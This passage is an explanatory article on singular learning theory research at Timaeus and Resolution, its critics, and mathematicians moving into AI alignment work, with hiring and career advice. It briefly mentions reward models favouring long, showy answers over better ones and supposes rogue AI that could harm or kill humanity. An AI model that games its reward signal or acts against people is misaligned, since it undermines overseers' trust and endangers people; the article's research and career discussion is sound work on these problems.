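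Algebraic geometry has a general method for such cases, called resolution of singularities. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that one can always change coordinates so that a function of this kind becomes, near each point, a product of powers, which makes the volumes easy to calculate. According to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), Watanabe was the first to use this method to connect the geometry of a model with how the model learns.

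Nobody can do this calculation for a large language model, so researchers estimate λ. They start from the trained network and move its parameters in random steps, with a pull back towards the starting point. Along the way they measure the average rise in loss, which is smaller when λ is lower.

### Results

Murfet and his collaborators first looked for stages of learning in a language model with about three million parameters. Changes in λ divided its training into four or five stages that were mostly invisible in the loss.

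In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues examined the same model more closely. It has 16 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They used susceptibility, a quantity from physics that describes how a system responds to a small disturbance, such as how a material responds to a magnetic field. They disturbed the parameters of one head at a time and checked whether the model's overall loss and its loss on a particular next token rose together. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, which they plotted in two dimensions at four points in training.

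The plots showed the model forming a known mechanism, the induction circuit, which continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. They also showed a structure that nobody had noticed before, a "spacing fin" of spaces and line breaks, which the team linked to counting spaces. The plots were broadly similar for four models trained from different random starts. The method appeals to alignment researchers because it might let them find something in a model without knowing beforehand what to look for. So far they have done this in a tiny model, where the new structure was harmless.

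*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the method to Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters. It identified 510 interpretable clusters of tokens, and 50.8% of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a more widely used tool for interpreting neural networks. The clustered tokens still grouped together when the team measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

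Urdshals and colleagues tested λ on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. If λ measures the precision a solution needs, a model with a low λ should still work after coarse rounding. They rounded each model's parameters to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5, and repeated this at many points in training. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), though they left some points out of the fit. The UK AISI funded the work. One use is judging the risk of theft, because a model that compresses well is easier to steal.

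The rounding experiment also independently checks the estimates, which matters because nobody knows the true λ of a large model. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the random search and probably differ from the true values. Even so, the measure is spreading beyond Timaeus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, cites evidence that λ can distinguish models trained in different ways when their training losses are similar.

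The result closest to practical alignment work came in September 2026. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network trained on human choices to predict which of two answers people prefer. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from a nine-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's Gemma 2. They measured how each training example affected the model's losses on a benchmark called RM-Bench, used these measurements to calculate the weight each example should have, and retrained the model on the reweighted data. *Patterning* (2026) had introduced this technique, but only for small models and artificial tasks.

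Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the showier style, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part, where the better answer does. The retrained model therefore relied less on style, but its overall score hardly changed. Using a more detailed target raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the hard part and 1.7 overall, but lowered the score on a separate benchmark by 4.3 points. The best comparable method had a reported gain of 13.2 points on the hard part, for a different model.

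More encouragingly, the same weights reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and partly worked on a model from another family. Retraining had also damaged the model's judgement of sensitive questions it should answer, but the team traced most of this damage to a small class of training examples. They treat style as a test case for alignment, arguing that developers who cannot control something so trivial have little reason to expect to control anything important.

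### Does SLT explain why networks generalise?

Joar Skalse, who had himself studied why neural networks generalise, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023 that singular learning theory (SLT) does not explain it. A polynomial with 500,000 coefficients fitted to 50,000 points will usually predict new points badly, yet a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of digits does well on new images. Introductions to SLT had suggested that this is because learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient (λ), these solutions are simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

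Skalse argued that a low λ does not imply a simple function. He described a polynomial learner with 15 parameters that, he argued, gives a more complicated function a lower λ than a simpler one. This learner should generalise badly even though SLT applies to it. In his view, the explanation for why neural networks generalise well has to come from how they turn parameters into functions, which SLT in general does not specify.

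Murfet was not sure that the coefficients in this example were what Skalse said, but he agreed that one could build such a machine. He said λ measures how hard it is to refine a solution within a given model, not how simple the function itself is. In his view, SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. He said it does not explain why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, though it reduces much of that question to why their λ is low. Skalse said this gap was exactly his criticism, and agreed that the reduction was real progress.

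Murfet also granted that some of the introductory writing had misled people, and said he now saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and how structure emerges. Skalse thought it might well help there, so the two ended up disagreeing little about the mathematics. But anyone who joined the programme because they thought it had explained generalisation would have been mistaken.

### Does it describe real networks?

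Timaeus acknowledged at its launch that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in training or whether they were a good target for alignment, and said that finding out was one of its top priorities. By May 2024 Murfet could point to the stages in the three-million-parameter model, but he told Filan that their relevance to very large models was still unclear. He added that the theory describes a Bayesian learner that sees more and more data, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, making small corrections to one set of parameters. Nobody has rigorously justified applying the theory's prediction for Bayesian learners to networks trained by gradient descent.

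Dmitry Vaintrob goes further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, arguing that the theory's main approximation would fail for realistic networks even if they were perfect Bayesian learners. SLT's theorems keep the number of parameters fixed while the amount of data grows without limit. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the theorems would apply only with an exponentially large amount of data.

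The theorems also require the flat directions to be exactly flat. In the one-parameter example, adding a tiny multiple of w² to the loss w⁴ changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2, although the curve looks the same at any practical scale. Vaintrob examined a network learning modular arithmetic and the approximation of a matrix by a product of smaller ones, and concluded that SLT's predictions fail in both cases.

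Vaintrob nevertheless admires the experiments at Timaeus, because he thinks they measure ordinary quantities of statistical physics, which remain meaningful whether or not the geometry of singularities explains them. The work on compression partly answers his criticism, since it shows that the estimated λ tracks something real in models with billions of parameters, but it does not show that this quantity is the λ of Watanabe's theorems. If he is right, the knowledge that has carried over best so far comes more from physics than from algebraic geometry, and *Patterning in Practice* does take its central calculation from statistical physics.

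### Does it help with alignment?

Murfet argues that singular learning theory is relevant to alignment because developers mostly try to align models by changing their training data. He agrees with Soares that some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, explain so much that a model may learn them deeply, while the good behaviour developers add may remain shallow and fail when circumstances change. A theory of how data shapes a network might show which patterns a model has learned more deeply. Hoogland (2025) argues more broadly from history in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, comparing AI with steam engines, which became safer once people understood the science behind them.

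In *Timaeus in 2024*, published in February 2025, Timaeus said that it had scaled its methods to billions of parameters, and that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even in large models. It acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or that better understanding would make AI safer. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The reward-model result came 19 months after the report, in models well below the frontier. This is progress towards a practical use, but slower than Timaeus had hoped.

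### Whom Timaeus hired

Murfet advertised for two research assistants in 2024. Timaeus then published three larger notices, in early 2025, January 2026 and April 2026.

| Notice | Roles | Degree required of scientists | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | One research lead, two scientists, one engineer | Bachelor's; doctorate or equivalent for the lead | $70,000–140,000 a year |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers on contract | Graduate degree or equivalent | $50–100 an hour |
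| April 2026 | Three scientists, one engineer, possibly a research lead | Graduate degree or equivalent; doctorate preferred for theorists | $80,000–200,000 a year |

In all three, Timaeus wanted some familiarity with its research but did not require deep knowledge of SLT. It was willing to let recruits learn the theory on the job, as one would expect if it believed the transfer claim. Mathematics was only part of the work. In April 2026 Timaeus described three kinds of scientist: a theorist who can prove theorems, an experimentalist with strong programming skills, and a statistician who can improve the random sampling behind its estimates. For the theorist, programming was an advantage but not a requirement. Engineers needed only a bachelor's degree or equivalent, but had to be able to run experiments on models with up to about 100 billion parameters.

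By then Timaeus had about 20 people, up from four at the start, and relied heavily on AI assistants for calculations, code and experiments. It said the bottleneck had moved from doing the work to checking it, and that it particularly valued people who had supervised graduate students. This preference favours mid-career academics over gifted undergraduates. Timaeus also announced a fellowship for tenured faculty and other senior researchers who wanted to keep their posts. The fellowship removes much of the risk of moving, which was considerable for the contractors of January 2026, whose jobs depended on grants lasting six months to a year.

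### Resolution

In mid-2026 Murfet, who had given up tenure, joined Hoogland, van Wingerden and alignment researchers from the UK AISI in founding a much larger organisation, Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution's research. He explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the name comes partly from Hironaka's resolution of singularities. The founders treat SLT as one approach among several. They think it may show when to intervene in a model's training but cannot show what behaviour to aim for, which they hope to learn from other research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

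The new organisation has also absorbed part of MIRI's old programme. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists Garrabrant and Abram Demski among the team's members, two years after MIRI closed the team they had belonged to. Gillen doubts that the work will be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

Resolution plans to grow to between 40 and 80 full-time staff within two years and wants people with research experience. It does not currently plan to recruit researchers who need substantial mentoring, and acknowledges that this could reduce their opportunities. Gillen's team, however, intends to take on interns and junior researchers after it has hired more experienced ones.

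## Mathematicians and physicists who switched in 2025 and 2026, and their advice

Resolution began hiring when many established mathematicians were wondering whether their field had a future. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often points in a plane can lie one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), mathematicians widely considered the result good enough for their top journals. Coda Story noted that OpenAI released ten more results on 1 August. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* describes an October release of 722 papers with solutions created by AI.

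In early August, leading mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what would be left for people to do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026). In *Mathematicians need to act*, Chu compared mathematics to weaving, which was also once a respected and well-paid profession.

People who fear for their jobs can end up joining the companies that build the most powerful AI systems without being concerned about alignment. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, posted on LessWrong in July 2026, an academic mathematician wrote that people who had led top research groups for decades were joining OpenAI without having thought for five minutes about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The author mainly wanted someone to talk to them before they signed,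 and called recruiting them to alignment a stretch goal. After conversations with the author, about 20 acquaintances put the risk above 5%, largely because they already trusted the author.

Another mathematician, Xiaoyu He, thinks the profession has unusual leverage. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes He as arguing that universities supply much of the AI companies' staff, that advances in AI's mathematical ability partly drive AI research, and that many unsolved safety problems are mathematical. The first two points are reasons for mathematicians to be careful about whom they help, and only the third is a reason to retrain. Safety is a small part of the profession's own planning. After thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) mentioned AI safety in one of its seven main recommendations,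 as one aim of partnerships with industry and government.

### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal at age 38 on 23 July 2026 and announced at a press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day he said he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

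Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes Jacob Tsimerman's decade of growing concern about existential risk, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on how AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity. He expects AI to surpass mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped taking graduate students because a conventional project might prepare them for a career that will not exist. He chose OpenAI because he thinks the best place to work on safety is inside a machine-learning laboratory, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*.

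Tsimerman made the move because the problem already worried him, and probably not for money. As a graduate student he spent two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part time for another investment firm, then went back to mathematics because he preferred long, open-ended projects. He is the kind of recruit that the people who wanted to hire Terence Tao had hoped for.

Accounts differ on whether he left his university. BetaKit wrote that he was leaving. According to the notes to his podcast interview with Jaimungal (2026), he was leaving academia temporarily and grieving as he did so. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that he took leave. He more likely took leave, since Be Giant still called him a Toronto professor in September.

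The machine-learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared the appointment to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. Tsimerman's record is a partial answer, because he regularly applies tools from one area to another that has not yet used them. In 2018 he and two collaborators proved a conjecture from the 1970s in Hodge theory using techniques from his work on the André-Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic to geometry, though both areas are within pure mathematics. In alignment, he hopes to help understand how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that they will not act in unintended ways, but he will face the same difficulty as Aaronson, that nobody knows how to state such a claim formally.

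His main visible contribution so far is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. He became its scientific director in September. MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, teach them existing theory quickly, and publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review is too slow. Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant reported whether he would also stay at OpenAI. His case is good evidence that an eminent mathematician will switch fields, but it doesn't yet show what one can do after switching, because MAISI's first full semester starts in January 2027.

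### From the Institute for Advanced Study to ARC

A physicist who joined ARC has written a much fuller account of a slower move into alignment. His 2026 essay ends by urging readers to apply to ARC, so he has a reason to make it sound attractive, but he is frank about ARC's earlier confusion and his own detours.

ARC starts from the idea that striking mathematical facts usually have explanations. A language model's low loss is a striking fact about a very large mathematical object. If researchers could explain it, they would know whether the model does well for the right reasons, which testing alone can't establish. If a network misbehaves on none of a million random inputs, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about three in a million. An explanation of how the network produces its outputs might rule out much rarer failures.

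In 2023, the physicist read a thread about Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot and became afraid that AI would end his career. He asked a friend at ARC how he could help, worked through a long reading list and visited for a week. His project was to approximate the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant but far harder to compute, for a type of random matrix. He could do the mathematics but could not explain how it related to AI safety. At ARC, only Paul Christiano could make the connection clear to him, and his understanding faded after Christiano left the room.

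He then took a position at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, one of the most coveted in theoretical physics. During 2024 he spent more time on neural networks than on physics, working with the group of Boris Hanin, a Princeton mathematician who studies machine-learning theory. He wrote papers that would count as academic output but also felt somewhat like alignment research. He thinks that academics did not receive them especially well and that they are no use for alignment. But he learned the basics of a field that matters to ARC and that nobody there had formal training in.

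A short visit in April 2025 led to ten weeks at ARC that summer. Early on he listed what ARC's plan would require, guessed the probability of each step given the ones before it, and multiplied the guesses to get an 8.5% chance of success. He took this as a reason to give up until another visitor pointed out that an 8.5% chance of protecting everyone from rogue AI was worth a great deal. His colleagues' estimates were not much higher. He recalculates the figure every couple of months and asks readers to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

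Christiano had to step away from the work that summer after a road accident, and the others made progress without him. By the end of the visit, several people could explain the agenda to outsiders. ARC offered the physicist a job, and for one semester he tried to divide his time between Princeton and Berkeley. But he missed developments at ARC, and in Princeton he thought about alignment even at lunch with some of the best physicists alive. In December 2025 he told the institute he was leaving.

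He still uses his physics at ARC, though he has not yet persuaded his colleagues that they need quantum field theory. He works with tensor networks, which represent large arrays of numbers as connected smaller ones, and the replica trick, a method for averaging over random systems. He has also used a case from particle physics to question one of ARC's conjectures.

The move took him more than two years, only part of which he spent retraining. For much of that time he was reluctant to leave physics, and ARC could not yet explain its plan to a newcomer. He thinks that if he had joined at the start of 2024, he would have gained different skills and about as many citations. He knew the mathematics but still needed the long explanation that MIRI had hoped well-defined problems would make unnecessary.

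### Problems and places for newcomers

Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians is a survey arranged by field, so that a logician, probabilist, algebraist or geometer can turn straight to familiar material. In each section, Levine explains why the topic matters for safety, presents a theorem, and ends with a problem for someone who has never worked on AI. Levine asks mathematicians to take up "civic" mathematics, choosing what to prove partly by how much it would benefit people.

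One open problem is how long a proof search two programs need before they cooperate. Levine suggests that a newcomer first pick two simple programs and a weak logical system, run the search on a computer, and tabulate the smallest search limit at which the programs cooperate. This is an easy way to start, but in Muehlhauser's experience people worked happily on this kind of task and drifted away from alignment.

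Levine has also opened a public repository of problems, and says that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of them, in eight research agendas, while the survey was being prepared. Aaronson had complained that good problems were scarce. There are now many problems, but people who understand alignment will have to find out how many are good.

Jobs have multiplied too, though not as fast as applicants. The physicist recalls few options for theorists in mid-2025 and now recommends several organisations besides ARC, including Resolution, MAISI and RESI (the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence). Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded RESI to develop safety guarantees that can be analysed before a system is deployed. But a mathematician leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics reported in the LessWrong discussion that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped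 taking applications, because it had too many and Resolution was giving its managers' time to less developed areas. This is discouraging for theorists, since learning theory is one of the most natural areas for them to apply to.

Nobody appears to have published figures on recruits' outcomes by their original field. MATS has reported the share of postdocs among its participants, but not what became of them by field. A useful count would start with everyone who began a fellowship or a long visit, and record who was still in alignment research two years later and what they had produced. Without it, readers can't estimate the odds from success stories, because a physicist who spends a summer at ARC, finds the work pointless and leaves is unlikely to write an essay about it. Success stories also can't show that physicists do better than computer scientists would have done in the same posts.

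### Does research taste keep its value?

In a 2026 guide for mathematicians considering AI safety, alkjash argues that the field needs mathematicians even if AI will soon prove theorems better than people. Models can now handle the routine calculation, alkjash writes, which leaves people to contribute "research taste", the ability to choose the right questions and find good ways to formalise them. Alkjash adds that nobody has better taste than mathematicians. The argument assumes that models are worse than people at judging research and that taste formed in mathematics works in alignment.

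The evidence on whether knowing what to ask still matters is anecdotal and mixed. In the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, one commenter said that the big breakthroughs so far had come from strong professionals who asked models to prove important results, which suggests that it does. The post's author, however, described academics alarmed by daily news of amateurs who asked a model for a career-defining theorem and got one. Models can also propose questions, as those in Levine's repository show, but the number of problems there is little evidence of their quality.

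A better reason to expect taste to last comes from alkjash's explanation of why models became so good at mathematics. Developers can train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, without paying people to judge each attempt. A computer can't check in the same way whether a question was worth asking, so people should keep their advantage longest in judging that. Much of theoretical alignment also lacks a mechanical check, as did the work on which Yudkowsky expected eminent outsiders to do badly.

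The second part of the argument has hardly any evidence behind it. A mathematician's taste comes from years of seeing which questions in a particular area led somewhere. The physicist at ARC had good taste in physics, and still spent a year on papers he now considers useless for alignment. Researchers could test the claim directly by having mathematicians judge alignment proposals when they enter the field and again a year later, and comparing their choices with those of experienced alignment researchers. For now, research taste is a poor reason to skip learning the subject, though it is a reason to think that a mathematician who has learned it will stay useful for some time.

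### Advice by stage of career

An older guide for theorists, based on private conversations with more than 20 safety researchers, suggests a quick first test, which is to spend some hours on the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, proposing solutions and looking for flaws in other people's. Anyone who enjoys that will probably not be miserable in the field. The test is still good because the problem remains open. The *Mathematics for Safe AI* page of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, lists a project on the problem among 15 that the agency funds with up to £500,000 each.

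For students and recent graduates, alkjash recommends starting a reading group, contacting their university's AI safety society and then trying a short fellowship. The main programmes on alkjash's list have quite different requirements.

| Programme | Length | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Foundation Fellowship | 8 weeks | Full-time, remote |
| SPAR | 3 months | Part-time, remote, with a mentor |
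| MATS | About 3 months | With a mentor; includes theory; can lead to an extension |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | With a mentor; for people from fields such as mathematics, neuroscience and philosophy |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Funded, with a mentor; experimental work |

A mentor matters more to a student than to a professor. The researchers behind the older guide agreed that people can rarely learn independence and judgement alone, and usually learn them during a doctorate in any subject, so some of them recommended a mathematics doctorate with plenty of freedom. That advice is riskier now. If Tsimerman's forecast is even roughly right, a student who finishes in 2031 cannot count on an academic job in mathematics as a fallback, and should at least choose a supervisor who will allow work on AI.

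Postdocs can learn most from the physicist's case. He got far more from his visits of one and ten weeks than from the year of compromise between them, and he regrets trying to hold two jobs in two cities. Part-time work suited Aaronson because he had a separate problem he could solve from Texas, while the physicist was trying to follow an agenda his colleagues were still inventing. Someone joining a group with a shared and changing plan probably has to work there in person.

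Tenured academics now have better choices than either man had. Without giving up their posts, they can spend a semester at MAISI or apply for the senior fellowship at Timaeus. There are also shorter meetings, such as the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, which ran for nearly six weeks in late 2025. In alkjash's view, senior people may do better by writing directly to an organisation than by applying to a fellowship.

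How much programming a recruit needs depends on the job. According to the older guide, mathematicians can pick up machine learning as they go, while people without mathematics struggle to learn it later. Timaeus's vacancies are consistent with this, since they don't require theorists to program. The guide also recommends posting code or summaries of other people's research to prove one's knowledge, but these now prove much less because an AI system can write both in minutes. LessWrong automatically rejected alkjash's own guide, which acknowledges help from Claude and ChatGPT. An original result, or a recommendation from someone who has watched the applicant work, should count for more.

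Other old advice is out of date for simpler reasons. According to the older guide, there are many openings, and people usually enter the field through organisations connected with effective altruism. Theorists should still apply widely, but they should first check which teams are accepting applications, and they can now also enter through mathematics institutes. In August 2026, ARIA moved the area of research covered in Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023) into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

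Donors already provide hundreds of millions of dollars a year for safety research, and alkjash, who is optimistic about funding, cites projections that this will rise tenfold once certain AI companies sell shares to the public. Mathematicians may soon find it easier to get money from these donors than from the US National Science Foundation. The forecast depends on the stock market, which is a greater risk for a postdoc who resigns because of it than for an established professor. Even experienced theorists can be without a grant, as Abram Demski was when he looked for one after leaving MIRI.

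The risk of moving therefore falls mostly on people without tenure. Tsimerman can return to Toronto, but the physicist gave up a post he is unlikely to be offered again. The sensible order for a postdoc is to visit for a few weeks, then stay for a full summer, and resign only after receiving a written offer. The physicist had a written offer by the end of his summer at ARC, and he came to regret the semester he then spent commuting.
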